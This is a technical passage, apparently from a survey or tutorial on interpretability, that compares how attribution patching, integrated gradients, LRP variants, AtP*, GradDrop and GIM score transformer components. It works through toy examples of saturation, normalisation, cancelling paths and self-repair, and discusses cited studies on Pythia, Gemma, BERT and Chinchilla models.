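A pruning result does not always test the attribution scores in the same paper. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP to score the heads of a translation model, and also removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian model with only a small loss in translation quality. But it chose which heads to remove by training a gate for each one, and the rest of the model could adapt during that training. The result shows that the model could translate almost as well with few encoder heads. Testing the LRP ranking would have required removing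 heads in order of relevance while keeping the model's weights fixed.

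## Where the methods disagree about a single component

Attribution patching, integrated gradients and LRP can give very different scores to the same component, even when all three approximate the same effect. They disagree because of the nonlinear steps between the component and the metric, where attribution patching uses the slope at the original input and most LRP rules for transformers hold one factor constant. When there is only one nonlinear step, we can work out each method's error by hand.

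Every score in the examples is a predicted change in the metric, so the LRP scores are in the RelP form. Integrated gradients vary only the one component, so they give the exact effect when computed with enough points.

### Flat regions

Suppose the metric is m = 1 − ReLU(1 − a), where *a* is the component's activation. The metric equals *a* when *a* is below 1 and stays at 1 above that. The activation is 2 on the original input and 0 on the patch input, so patching the component lowers the metric from 1 to 0, an exact effect of −1.

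At a = 2 the metric is flat, so the gradient is 0 and attribution patching gives a score of 0. LRP also gives 0, because the ReLU's input is −1 and a ReLU with a negative input passes no relevance back. Integrated gradients averages the slope along the path, which is 0 over the first half and 1 over the second. Multiplying that average, 0.5, by the change in a, −2, gives a score of −1.

This kind of miss occurs when a component supplies more of a signal than the model needs. Whether it occurs also depends on the patch input. A patch that lowered the activation only to 1.5 would have no effect, so a score of 0 would be correct.

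The opposite error occurs when the original activation is on the slope and the patch moves it into the flat region. From a = 0.9 to a = 5, attribution patching predicts a rise of 4.1, but the metric rises by only 0.1. This error does less harm in practice, because exact patching of the top-scoring components will reveal it.

Gemma 2 caps each final logit *o* between −30 and 30 with the function κ tanh(o/κ), where κ = 30. The function flattens gradually, and its slope falls from 1 at a raw logit of 0 to 0.42 at 30. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, patched single directions in the final hidden state of Gemma-2-9B and used gradients to predict the largest effect any one direction could have. In 47 of 71 tasks, they found a direction whose exact effect was larger than the prediction. When they removed the cap, they found no such direction.

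### GELU and the identity rule

GELU multiplies its input *x* by a gate Φ(x), and LRP's identity rule treats the gate as a constant. If the metric is GELU's output and x = 1 on the original input, the output and the gate are both 0.841, and the full slope, which includes the change in the gate, is 1.083.

| Patch | Exact effect | Identity rule | AtP |
|---|---|---|---|
| x from 1 to 0 | −0.841 | −0.841 | −1.083 |
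| x from 1 to −1 | −1.000 | −1.683 | −2.167 |

The identity rule is exactly right for the first patch and 68% too large for the second. A little algebra gives the size of its error for any replacement value x′:

exact effect − identity-rule score = x′ · (Φ(x′) − Φ(x))

The error is zero only if x′ is zero or the input doesn't change, so a good result with zero ablation is weak evidence that the rule will do well with a patch input.

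For small changes, attribution patching is more accurate than the identity rule. If *x* falls from 1 to 0.9, the exact effect is −0.107, attribution patching gives −0.108 and the identity rule gives −0.084. Starting from *x* = 1, the identity rule becomes more accurate only when the replacement value is below about 0.4.

The identity rule and attribution patching both fail when the neuron is off for the original input but on for the patch input. Moving *x* from −3 to 1 raises the output by 0.845, but the identity rule predicts a rise of 0.005 and attribution patching predicts a fall of 0.048. GELU is almost flat at −3, so this case is close to the earlier one in the ReLU's flat region.

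Scoring a neuron by its activation after GELU, as Kramár and colleagues did throughout, removes part of the problem. This choice makes no difference to exact patching, but it takes one nonlinear step out of the path that the gradient has to approximate. For scoring the edges that lead into a neuron, they also suggest correcting the approximation by estimating the change in the neuron's input linearly, then recomputing the activation function exactly.

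There is little direct evidence on the identity rule in real models. RelP's much higher correlations for MLP outputs come from runs that also changed the normalisation rule, so they don't show how much the identity rule contributed. Older results for LRP on transformers don't show this either because, as Arras and colleagues point out, early implementations applied LRP's rules only inside the attention blocks and skipped the MLPs' activation functions.

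### Normalisation

Suppose that x₁ is the part of the residual stream that favours "Mary", x₂ is a part that says nothing about either name, and the metric is x₁ after division by the length of the whole vector:

m = x₁ / √(x₁² + x₂²)

With x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 4, the length is 5 and the metric is 0.6. LRP's normalisation rule treats this length as a constant.

| Change | Exact effect | AtP | Constant-scale rule |
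|---|---|---|---|
| Set x₁ to 0 | −0.6 | −0.384 | −0.6 |
| Set x₂ to 0 | +0.4 | +0.384 | 0 |

When x₁ is removed, the constant-scale rule gives the exact effect, while attribution patching gives only 64% of it. Reducing x₁ also reduces the divisor, which at first offsets part of the loss, and the gradient includes this offset. A smaller divisor makes no difference once x₁ is zero, but attribution patching extrapolates linearly from the gradient and so applies the offset over the whole change.

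Removing x₂ changes only the divisor, which falls from 5 to 3, so the metric rises to 3/3 = 1. Attribution patching comes within 4% of this effect, but the constant-scale rule misses it completely. That rule corrects attribution patching's error on x₁ by ignoring changes in the divisor, so it misses any component that matters only because it changes the vector's length. In a language model, such a component could write a large vector unrelated to the two names and so shrink the logit difference between them.

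The error has the same form as for GELU. If a rule holds a factor *g* constant in a product g · v, then

exact effect − score = v′ · (g′ − g)

where the primes mark the values after the patch. For GELU, *g* is the gate and *v* is the neuron's input. For normalisation, *g* is 1 divided by the length and *v* is x₁. Removing x₁ makes v′ zero, so the error vanishes. Removing x₂ leaves v′ = 3 and changes *g* from 1/5 to 1/3, which gives an error of 0.4.

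Nanda recommended holding the scale fixed when patching large components such as the whole residual stream. The patched vector often has about the same length as the original but points in a different direction, so the scale barely changes, while the gradient at the original vector is a poor guide to a point so far away. Kramár and colleagues analyzed a model that only divides a vector by its length. In that model, holding the scale fixed gives no error if the two vectors have the same length. Except for patches that extend the vector further in its original direction, it also gives a smaller error than the plain gradient whenever the angle between the two vectors is more than 60 degrees. It often does worse than the plain gradient when the patched vector is close to the original.

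This analysis suggests using the plain gradient for single heads and neurons, which change the residual stream only slightly, and a fixed scale for the residual stream. RelP's results are consistent with using a fixed scale there, since its residual-stream correlations were higher than attribution patching's in all eight models. But RelP also froze the activation gates, and Kramár and colleagues didn't test their analysis on a trained model.

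### Attention weights

Suppose an attention head copies a signal of size 1 from the token "Mary", and the experimenter changes only that token's score *s*. If *s* is measured relative to the other tokens' scores, the softmax reduces to the sigmoid function and the metric is sigmoid(*s*), which rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve.

The head gives "Mary" 99.3% of its attention on the original input, where s = 5, and 0.7% on the patch input, where s = −5.

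| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Exact effect | −0.987 |
| AtP | −0.066 |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 0 |
| IG, ten points at the middle of ten equal steps | −0.987 |

Attribution patching captures less than 7% of the effect. The slope at s = 5 is only 0.0066, because raising s can't add much to a weight that is already 99.3%. Researchers call such a weight saturated. Patching in the other direction doesn't help, because the slope at s = −5 is just as small.

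AttnLRP does send relevance through the softmax, but it uses the softmax's ordinary gradient. Suppose the other token's score is zero and the experimenter sets *s* to zero too. The metric falls by 0.493. AttnLRP should predict this drop, but it gives the score a relevance of only 0.017, because the half-rule first gives the attention weight half the relevance and the small gradient then reduces it further. So AttnLRP also misses almost all of a saturated head's effect.

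### Recomputing the softmax

Kramár and colleagues found two causes of missed components, one of them saturation, when they tested attribution patching on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. Their corrected method, AtP*, addresses each cause separately. They were mainly concerned with misses because they then patched the top-ranked components exactly, which would reveal any that were wrongly ranked high.

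One test on Pythia-12B treated each head's query and key vectors at every token position as separate components. How strongly a head attends from one position to another depends on how well the query at the first matches the key at the second. The original prompt asked for Barcelona's country, and the patch prompt asked for Beijing's. Attribution patching placed many queries and keys far below their true rank. For many of these, patching changed an attention weight a great deal, which is the pattern saturation would produce.

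The correction recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only after it. For a query, the experimenter combines the query from the patch run with the keys from the original run and computes the new attention weights. If A_k is the original weight on token *k* and A′_k is the new one, the score is

Σ (A′_k − A_k) · ∂m/∂A_k, summed over tokens k

In the sigmoid example, the weight changes by −0.987 and the gradient at the weight is 1, so the corrected score is exact.

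Keys take more work to correct, because changing one key changes the attention weights at every later position that attends to it. Recomputing every softmax separately for every key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by rescaling the other tokens' weights, which stay in the same proportions when one token's score changes. If three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a patched key lowers the first to 0.1, the other two rise to 0.54 and 0.36. The time then grows only with the square of the length, as it does for attention itself. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

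In the Barcelona test, this correction accounted for most of the improvement. It removes only the error from the softmax directly after the query or key. If the head's output feeds a second saturated head in a later layer, the score still depends on that second head's small gradient. The same correction should work with the published version of RelP, which also leaves the softmax's ordinary gradient in place.

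### Paths that cancel

A component can affect the output directly through the residual stream and indirectly through later layers. If the two effects have opposite signs and almost cancel, a small error in estimating one of them can cause an attribution method to miss the component.

Suppose a component's direct effect is −2.0 and its indirect effect is +1.8, so the exact total effect is −0.2. If attribution patching estimates the direct effect correctly but overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, as +1.98, its estimate of the total is −0.02, a tenth of the exact value.

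The remedy in AtP* is GradDrop. The experimenter repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's *L* layers, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. This gives *L* different scores for every component, which GradDrop combines as

GradDrop(n) = (1 / (L − 1)) · Σ |AtP score of n with layer ℓ blocked|, summed over layers ℓ

The divisor is L − 1 because blocking the component's own layer always gives zero.

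Suppose the model in the example has 24 layers and the whole indirect effect goes through one of them. Blocking that layer leaves the direct effect, which has size 2.0. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other 22 gives 0.02. The combined score is (2.0 + 22 × 0.02) / 23 = 0.106. This is about half the exact effect but five times the original score, which may be enough to shortlist the component. Because GradDrop discards the sign and averages over models with different layers blocked, its score is useful for ranking components but not for estimating effect sizes.

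GradDrop is unlikely to miss a component that plain attribution patching finds. Suppose that, in a 24-layer model, the component's effect passes through only three layers after its own. Blocking any one of the other 20 layers then leaves the score unchanged, so the combined score is at least 20/23, or 87%, of the original.

To check whether cancellation caused the misses, Kramár and colleagues divided each component's direct effect by its total effect. A ratio well above 1 means something cancels most of the direct effect. Among neurons with a direct effect, the median ratio was 0.77. GradDrop corrected three especially large misses, on neurons with ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The first two ratios fit the explanation, but the third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation that caused its miss must have been between indirect paths.

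### When to use AtP*

GradDrop adds one backward pass per layer, though reusing intermediate results can roughly halve this. It also helps less when the experimenter averages over many prompts, because the near-cancellation usually occurs on particular prompts. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend different versions for different jobs:

| What the experimenter is scoring | Recommended method |
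|---|---|
| One prompt pair | AtP*, with both corrections |
| Attention components, averaged over many pairs | AtP with the recomputed softmax |
| Neurons after their activation function, averaged over many pairs | Plain AtP |

Kramár and colleagues mostly chose prompts with a clear mechanism for these tests. Attribution patching and AtP* did only somewhat worse on a pair of unrelated text passages, so the results don't seem to depend on carefully matched inputs. However, AtP* looked notably worse on the indirect-object task when they measured denoising effects instead of noising effects, and they had no satisfactory explanation.

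Their tests also don't show whether AtP* estimates the sizes of effects accurately, because they measured how many forward passes it took to find the components with the largest exact effects, which depends only on the ranking. They also deliberately averaged the two quantities differently. They took the absolute value of each AtP* score before averaging over prompts, but averaged the exact effects before taking the absolute value. A component that helps on half the prompts and harms on the other half can therefore get a high score and an exact effect near zero.

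AtP* can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues added a statistical check on the ones that it ranks low. The steps are:

1. Patch a random subset of all the components together, including each one with a small probability such as 1%, and record the effect. Repeat this many times.
2. For each component, subtract the mean effect of the subsets without it from the mean effect of the subsets with it. This estimates the component's own effect.
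3. For the components outside the shortlist, use a t-test to find the smallest effect size that the data can rule out for every one of them.

The result is a statement such as "with 99% confidence, no component outside the top 1,024 has an effect larger than this". The method doesn't use gradients, so saturation can't distort the estimate, but it assumes that effects roughly add up. If components interact in pairs, the estimate for one component is off by the inclusion probability times the sum of its interactions with all the others, so the subsets should be small.

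### LRP compared with leave-one-out effects

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares LRP scores with leave-one-out effects, meaning the fall in the output when only one part of the input is removed. The experiments removed text tokens by masking them and image pixels by setting them to zero. The study therefore tests scores for inputs, not for hidden components, although the relevance has to pass through every attention layer to reach the inputs.

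Their first result concerns the half-rule that AttnLRP uses for products. The function x₁x₂x₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4 has a value of 24. A program can compute it as (x₁x₂)x₃ or as x₁(x₂x₃), and the rule gives different answers:

| Input | Relevance with (x₁x₂)x₃ | Relevance with x₁(x₂x₃) | Exact loss when set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 2 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| x₂ = 3 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| x₃ = 4 | 12 | 6 | 24 |

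Both versions of the code have the same output and gradients, so a difference in scores can come from how someone wrote the code. Activation times gradient gives each input a score of 24, which matches the exact losses, but the scores add up to 72. The half-rule keeps the total at 24 but understates the effect of each input.

You and colleagues then looked for the same problem in a small attention network for recognising handwritten digits. They left out the softmax so that the network could multiply queries, keys and values in either order without changing its output. AttnLRP's scores under the two orders had a correlation of only 0.79, and their correlations with the leave-one-out effects were 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated gradients gave the same scores for both orders, but those scores had a correlation of −0.37 with the leave-one-out effects. A method can therefore give the same scores for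 equivalent code and still be wrong about single inputs. Integrated gradients moved all the pixels together along the path, so its scores need not match the effects of removing one pixel at a time.

The low correlations are harder to interpret than the disagreement between the two orders, because You et al. divided each set of scores by its sum, and dividing by a negative sum reverses the sign of a correlation. GPT-2 and similar models have a softmax between the query-key product and the values, which fixes the order of those multiplications. For these models, the result is a reason for caution about the half-rule, not a measurement of its error.

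The second result concerns the softmax. You et al. compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, the version of LRP that treats attention weights as constants, in the language model BERT. They used short sentences from film reviews (SST) and full reviews (IMDB).

| Method | SST, correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB, correlation with leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |
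| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |

Bypassing the softmax more than doubled the correlation on SST and made almost no difference on IMDB. You and colleagues also bypassed it in only some of BERT's 12 layers. On SST, bypassing it in layers 7 to 12 gave a correlation of 0.55, slightly better than bypassing it in all 12. They conclude that the softmax rule does the most harm in the middle and later layers. The IMDB results support this conclusion less well, because bypassing the softmax in the last two layers alone lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20.

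The methods ranked differently in a deletion test on the same data. You et al. removed tokens from most to least relevant, then in the reverse order, and scored each method by the gap between the two curves. On SST, AttnLRP scored 0.83, CP-LRP 0.79 and the leave-one-out effects 0.78. The exact single effects were therefore outscored in a deletion test on a real model, as they were in the three-component example.

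### Why bypassing the softmax can improve agreement

In the sigmoid example, holding the attention weights constant lost the whole effect. CP-LRP also holds them constant, yet it agreed better with the exact effects on SST. These results are compatible for several reasons.

When the softmax is saturated, AttnLRP is barely more accurate than CP-LRP, which bypasses the softmax. In the zero-replacement version of the example, where the effect through the softmax is largest, the exact loss is 0.493, but AttnLRP gives 0.017 and CP-LRP gives 0.

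AttnLRP can also add large errors where attention isn't saturated. Its softmax rule multiplies by the attention score, even though adding the same amount to every score leaves the attention weights unchanged. Suppose two tokens have equal scores, so each gets half the attention, and only the first carries a signal, worth 1. If both scores are 1, AttnLRP gives them relevances of 0.125 and −0.125, and the exact losses from setting each score to zero are 0.231 and −0.231. If both scores are 10, the relevances are 1.25 and −1.25, but the exact losses are only 0.5 and −0.5. At 100, the relevances are 12.5 and −12.5, and the exact losses don't change. Large but similar attention scores are one likely source of error, according to You and colleagues. Leaving out a term reduces the error whenever its estimate is further from the true value than zero is.

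The test also removed whole tokens. A token supplies both the key that attracts a head's attention and the value that the head copies, so CP-LRP can still give the token a reasonable score through the value. A query or key on its own can't receive relevance through the value, so CP-LRP gives it none through that head.

An experiment by Tanyel and Ayvaz gives an idea of how much of a typical effect goes through the values. They patched the full residual stream at one position at a time in six models of up to about 1 billion parameters, mostly on grammatical tasks. They then repeated the patches while holding all later attention weights at their original values. The sum of the effects over 18,221 places in the models was 90% as large as before. A rule that ignores changes in attention can therefore do well on average for residual-stream positions. But the larger effects make up most of the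 sum, so changes in attention could still account for nearly all of the effect at some places.

Comparing AttnLRP with CP-LRP doesn't isolate the effect of the softmax, because CP-LRP also gives the values all the relevance, while AttnLRP gives them half. You and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between the methods reflects both differences. An experiment that kept the half-rule but discarded the weights' share would separate the two effects. Arras and colleagues found that the better rule depended on the model, so the SST result is not a reason to use CP-LRP everywhere. For queries and keys, CP-LRP is the wrong choice in any model, and AtP with the recomputed softmax is better.

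### Gradients at the midpoint

Attribution patching takes the gradient at the original activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz instead take it halfway between the original and the patched activation:

midpoint score = (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂n, with the gradient taken at a + ½(a′ − a)

This is integrated gradients with a single, well-chosen point. For a smooth function and a small change, halving the change cuts attribution patching's error to about a quarter and the midpoint's error to about an eighth. The worked examples involve large changes, and there the results are mixed:

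| Patch | Exact effect | AtP | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU, x from 1 to 0 | −0.841 | −1.083 | −0.867 |
| GELU, x from 1 to −1 | −1.000 | −2.167 | −1.000 |
| Normalisation, x₁ removed | −0.6 | −0.384 | −0.616 |
| Normalisation, x₂ removed | +0.4 | +0.384 | +0.512 |
| Attention, s from 5 to −5 | −0.987 | −0.066 | −2.5 |

The midpoint is much better for GELU and for removing x₁, but worse for removing x₂. For attention, it overestimates the effect instead of missing it, because the sigmoid is steepest exactly halfway. An overestimate is the safer error when making a shortlist, but the midpoint can miss the effect too. If the patch moved *s* from 5 to −15, the midpoint would be −5, where the curve is almost flat again, and the score would be −0.13 for an exact effect of −0.993.

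In real models, Tanyel and Ayvaz tested the midpoint estimate at the last hidden state, where only the final normalisation and a linear map to the logits remain. They replaced the whole state with the one from the patch input, which changes the metric by exactly as much as changing the entire input. In 13 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, the midpoint estimate of the average effect was typically within 0.05% to 3.8% of the exact value, depending on the model. They left out the fourteenth model, Gemma-2-9B, because of its logit cap.

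They also compared the midpoint with the ordinary gradient on test sets that contained every pair in both directions. In theory, the midpoint's average error on such a set should be −0.5 times the ordinary gradient's. The median ratio was −0.52, and the two errors had opposite signs in 880 of 882 cases.

So the final normalisation causes only a small error when the experimenter replaces the whole state and averages over pairs in both directions. Midpoint gradients may still be inaccurate for components in earlier layers, because their effects also pass through activation functions and attention.

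If the component is a single direction in the residual stream, such as a latent concept, the midpoint has to be halfway along the change in that direction alone. Using the midpoint of the whole state's change brings back the larger kind of error.

The midpoint method saves no compute over exact patching for single components, and neither do integrated gradients that move one component at a time. The midpoint method is worth using when one gradient can be reused for many directions in the same state, as in Tanyel and Ayvaz's study. Other corrections use second derivatives to estimate how the slope changes (see "Running a full test and correcting unreliable scores").

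| Operation | Method | What the score misses |
|---|---|---|
| Flat region | AtP and LRP | Any effect that begins only after the activation has left the flat region |
| GELU | AtP | The change in slope between the original and patched inputs |
| GELU | Identity rule | The change in the gate, unless the replacement is zero |
| Normalisation | AtP | Part of the effect of removing a large component |
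| Normalisation | Constant-scale rule | Every effect through the vector's length |
| Attention | AtP | Most of the effect of a query or key when attention is saturated |
| Attention | Constant attention weights (CP-LRP) | Every effect on where the head attends |
| Attention | AttnLRP | Most of the effect when attention is saturated; it also exaggerates effects when scores are large but similar |
| Attention | AtP with recomputed softmax | Nonlinear effects after the head |
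| Direct and indirect paths that nearly cancel | AtP | The small remaining effect |
| Any steep step | Midpoint gradient | The effect, if the steep part lies away from the halfway point |

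## Where the methods disagree about components that act together

Two attribution methods can score the same component differently without either being wrong, because one may estimate the component's effect on its own and the other its share of a joint effect with other components. This can happen with as few as two components.

### A product and a redundant pair

Suppose components *a* and *b* both have an activation of 1, the metric is m = ab, and the experimenter removes a component by setting its activation to 0. Removing either component lowers the metric from 1 to 0, so each exact effect is −1. Attribution patching gives the same values, because the metric's gradient with respect to *a* is *b*, which is 1, and the activation changes by −1. But removing both components also lowers the metric by only 1, so the single effects add up to twice the joint effect.

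LRP's half-rule halves each gradient in a product, so it gives each component −0.5. Joint-path integrated gradients gives the same scores by moving both components from 1 to 0 together. When both are at level *t*, the gradient for *a* is *t*, which averages 0.5 over the path. Multiplying this average by the change in *a*, −1, gives −0.5.

The redundant pair from the three-component deletion example has the metric m = a + b − ab. As before, the exact effects and attribution patching scores are all 0, while joint-path integrated gradients gives each component −0.5. Removing both components lowers the metric by 1.

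| Metric at a = b = 1 | Exact single effects | AtP | Joint-path IG | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | −1, −1 | −1, −1 | −0.5, −0.5 | −1 |
| a + b − ab | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 | −1 |
| 0.5a + 0.5b | −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, −0.5 | −1 |

Joint-path integrated gradients gives the same scores in all three rows, so the scores don't show that removing one component is enough to switch off the behaviour in the first row but not in the second. The exact single effects differ between the rows, but they don't distinguish the redundant pair from two components that do nothing.

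No choice of method avoids this trade-off. Write m(a, b) for the original metric and a′ and b′ for the replacement values. The **interaction** of the two components is

I = m(a′, b′) − m(a′, b) − m(a, b′) + m(a, b)

and rearranging this gives

joint effect = effect of a alone + effect of b alone + I

The interaction, I, is +1 for the product and −1 for the redundant pair. If each component's score equals its single effect, the two scores add up to the joint effect minus I, so they match the joint effect only when I is zero. With more components, the difference between the joint effect and the total of the scores is the sum of all the interactions, including those among three or more components. That sum can be zero by chance, but we can't rely on it.

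In both examples, joint-path integrated gradients gives each component its single effect plus half of the interaction: −1 + 0.5 for the product and 0 − 0.5 for the redundant pair. This equals the average of the effects of removing the component first and removing it second, which are 0 and −1 for the redundant pair. The average is called the Shapley value, and game theorists use it to divide a payoff among players.

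For the redundant pair, the half-rule's scores again depend on how the code is written. The rule gives each component −0.5 if the code computes a + b − ab, but 0 if it computes the same quantity as 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), because both factors in that product are zero, which makes the gradients zero.

### Self-repair in language models

In a transformer, components that can replace each other are often in different layers, and the later one may do little until the earlier one is removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured each layer's **direct effect**, the amount its own output adds to the top token's logit when all other outputs and the final normalisation scale are held fixed. They also measured the total change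 in that logit when they ablated the layer by replacing its output with activations from 15 other prompts.

They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because removing a layer also deprives later layers of its output. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. To find out why, they removed one attention layer at a time and remeasured the direct effects of all later layers. In their examples, attention layer 20 contributed more after an earlier attention layer was removed. Late MLP layers, which had been lowering the top token's logit, lowered it less. At middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The response was most regular at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit to the removed layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the response.

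Wang and colleagues suggested that self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. DeepMind trained this Chinchilla model without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers and factual prompts to single heads and ordinary text. They replaced each head's output in Pythia-1B with its output on unrelated text, over 1 million tokens, and defined

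self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If removing a head lowers its direct effect by 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. On the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect, later parts of the model made up for some of the loss from removing many late heads, across several model families and sizes. But the amount varied widely between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the loss, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

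Part of this repair needs no other head or neuron. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the residual stream lowers the final normalisation scale from *S* to *S′*, which enlarges whatever remains. Rushing and Nanda derive the result for a head with only normalisation after it, where ΔDE is the change in its direct effect:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the original logit is 15, ΔDE is −0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale makes the drop 58% smaller than the head's direct effect.

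The type of ablation affects how often this happens. For one head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. On average across heads in many layers, normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat that figure as rough because they had to cap each token's share between 0 and 100% to get a usable average. They advise either freezing the normalisation scale during the intervention or avoiding zero ablation.

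The methods can also disagree because removing a head removes the later opposition to it. If a head adds *x* to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7*x* in response, the head's direct effect is *x*, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.3*x*. In Llama-7B, a single neuron often compensated for at least a tenth of a head's direct effect in this way. The neurons responsible changed from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for this compensation on more than 16% of the tokens studied, so an experimenter can't simply freeze a fixed list of neurons.

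### What a small exact effect can hide

Two toy models, adapted from McGrath and colleagues, show how self-repair affects exact patching when it is used as a reference. In both, a head has activation *a* = 1, a later component has activation *b*, and the metric is a + b. In the first model, the later component partly cancels the head, with b = −0.7a. In the second, it is a backup that activates only when the head's activation falls below one half, with b = ReLU(1 − 2a).

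| Later component | Metric, original | Metric with a = 0 | Exact effect of the head | Change in direct effect | AtP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes the head | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | −1 | −0.3 |
| Backup | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Attribution patching matches the exact effect in the first model because the opposition is linear. In the second, the backup is inactive at the original input, so it doesn't affect the gradient, and attribution patching gives the head −1. The exact effect is zero only because the backup would have supplied the metric in the head's place. A tester who uses exact effects as the reference would therefore count −1 as a large error, even though the head supplies the whole metric on the original input.

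The backup is even harder to find. Its activation is already 0 on the original input, so setting it to 0 changes nothing and its exact effect is zero. Every score that multiplies by the change in activation is also zero. Removing the head while holding the backup at 0 lowers the metric by 1, a drop that can't be predicted from either component's individual effect.

A small exact effect therefore shows that the model can do without a component in this setting, but the component may still carry relevant information. Measuring the direct effect as well can show when it does. The direct effect can't replace the exact effect, though, because a head that only passes information to later heads has no direct effect.

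In the numerical example of a head followed only by normalisation, RelP treats the normalisation scale as constant, so it leaves out the repair. It would predict a change of −0.5, but the exact effect is −0.21.

Rushing and Nanda think self-repair usually does limited damage to circuit finding. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they often stay near the top even when their measured effects shrink by a large fraction. Components of middling importance can end up on the wrong side of a threshold, especially if the model repairs some of them more than others.

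More recent studies question whether "repair" is the right description. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that adjacent layers add to the residual stream in unablated models. In five of seven model families, each layer's vector tended to point partly opposite to the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) similarly argues that the opposition already exists in the unmodified model and that ablation only weakens it.

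On this view, the first toy model better describes much apparent repair, and single effects would be small even without backups. However, the pattern was absent from GPT-2, which researchers have used for much of the work on indirect object identification. The amount of repair may also depend on model size. In the pruning experiments of *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), average repair shrank as models grew when the removed heads included many that retrieve information from the prompt. When the removed heads were random, average repair varied around zero.

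### When attention moves to a redundant token

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of self-repair inside a single attention head. Suppose a head attends equally to two tokens that carry the same signal. If the experimenter suppresses one token's attention score, the softmax moves its weight to the other, so the head's output barely changes.

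The gradient vanishes for the same reason. Write s_j for the attention weight on token *j* and g_j for the gradient of the metric with respect to that weight. The gradient for the token's attention score, before the softmax, is

s_j × Σ s_k (g_j − g_k), summed over the other tokens k

The terms for tokens with the same signal are zero because g_j equals g_k. The terms for tokens with other content are nearly zero because those tokens get almost no attention. Raising one token's score helps through that token but does almost as much harm by taking attention from the other token with the same signal.

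For example, an attention head might give three tokens scores of 5, 5 and 0. The first two tokens carry a signal of 1 and the third carries none. The attention weights are 0.498, 0.498 and 0.003, so the head's output is 0.997. Setting the first score to 0 lowers the output by only 0.003. Setting both high scores to 0 lowers it by 0.330, because all three tokens then get equal attention.

This case differs from the saturated head in "Where the methods disagree about a single component". For that head, changing one attention score had a large exact effect, which the gradient missed and recomputing the softmax recovered. Here, the exact effect of each token alone is tiny, so recomputing the softmax correctly gives it a tiny attribution. Any method that gives these tokens high attributions is measuring their effect as a set.

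**Gradient Interaction Modifications** (GIM), the method of Edin and colleagues, does this deliberately. It keeps the forward pass and changes the backward pass in three ways:

1. It recomputes the attention weights at a higher softmax temperature, which divides every attention score by a constant before the softmax and so spreads attention more evenly. The backward pass uses these flatter weights.
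2. It treats the normalisation scale as a constant, as LRP does.
3. It halves the gradients where the model multiplies two computed values: queries by keys, attention weights by values, and the two factors in a gated MLP. This is LRP's half-rule.

GIM is therefore close to AttnLRP, and the main new part is the flatter softmax. At a temperature of 2, the weights in the example become 0.480, 0.480 and 0.039. Using the gradient formula with these weights, and leaving aside GIM's other changes, gives these estimates for setting the high scores to 0:

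| Method | Score for each token | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Exact single effect | −0.003 | −0.007 |
| AtP | −0.008 | −0.017 |
| Gradient at temperature 2 | −0.095 | −0.189 |
| Joint-path IG | −0.165 | −0.330 |

Flattening the softmax gives an estimate much closer to the joint effect of −0.330 than attribution patching does, but that estimate is about 29 times too large for the single effect. Edin and colleagues chose the temperature of 2 empirically, using results from one model and two datasets.

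The halving has a clearer justification. In the example given for it, an input *X* = 3 produces a query of 4*X* = 12 and a key of 5*X* = 15. Their product is 180, and setting *X* to zero removes all of it. Activation times gradient predicts a loss of 360 because it counts *X* once through the query and once through the key, so halving gives the right answer. But removing a component that writes only to the query would also remove the whole 180, and the halved prediction for that component is only 90. The replacement value matters too. Changing *X* from 3 to 2 lowers the product by 100, while the ordinary gradient predicts 120 and the halved one predicts 60.

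### Results with GIM

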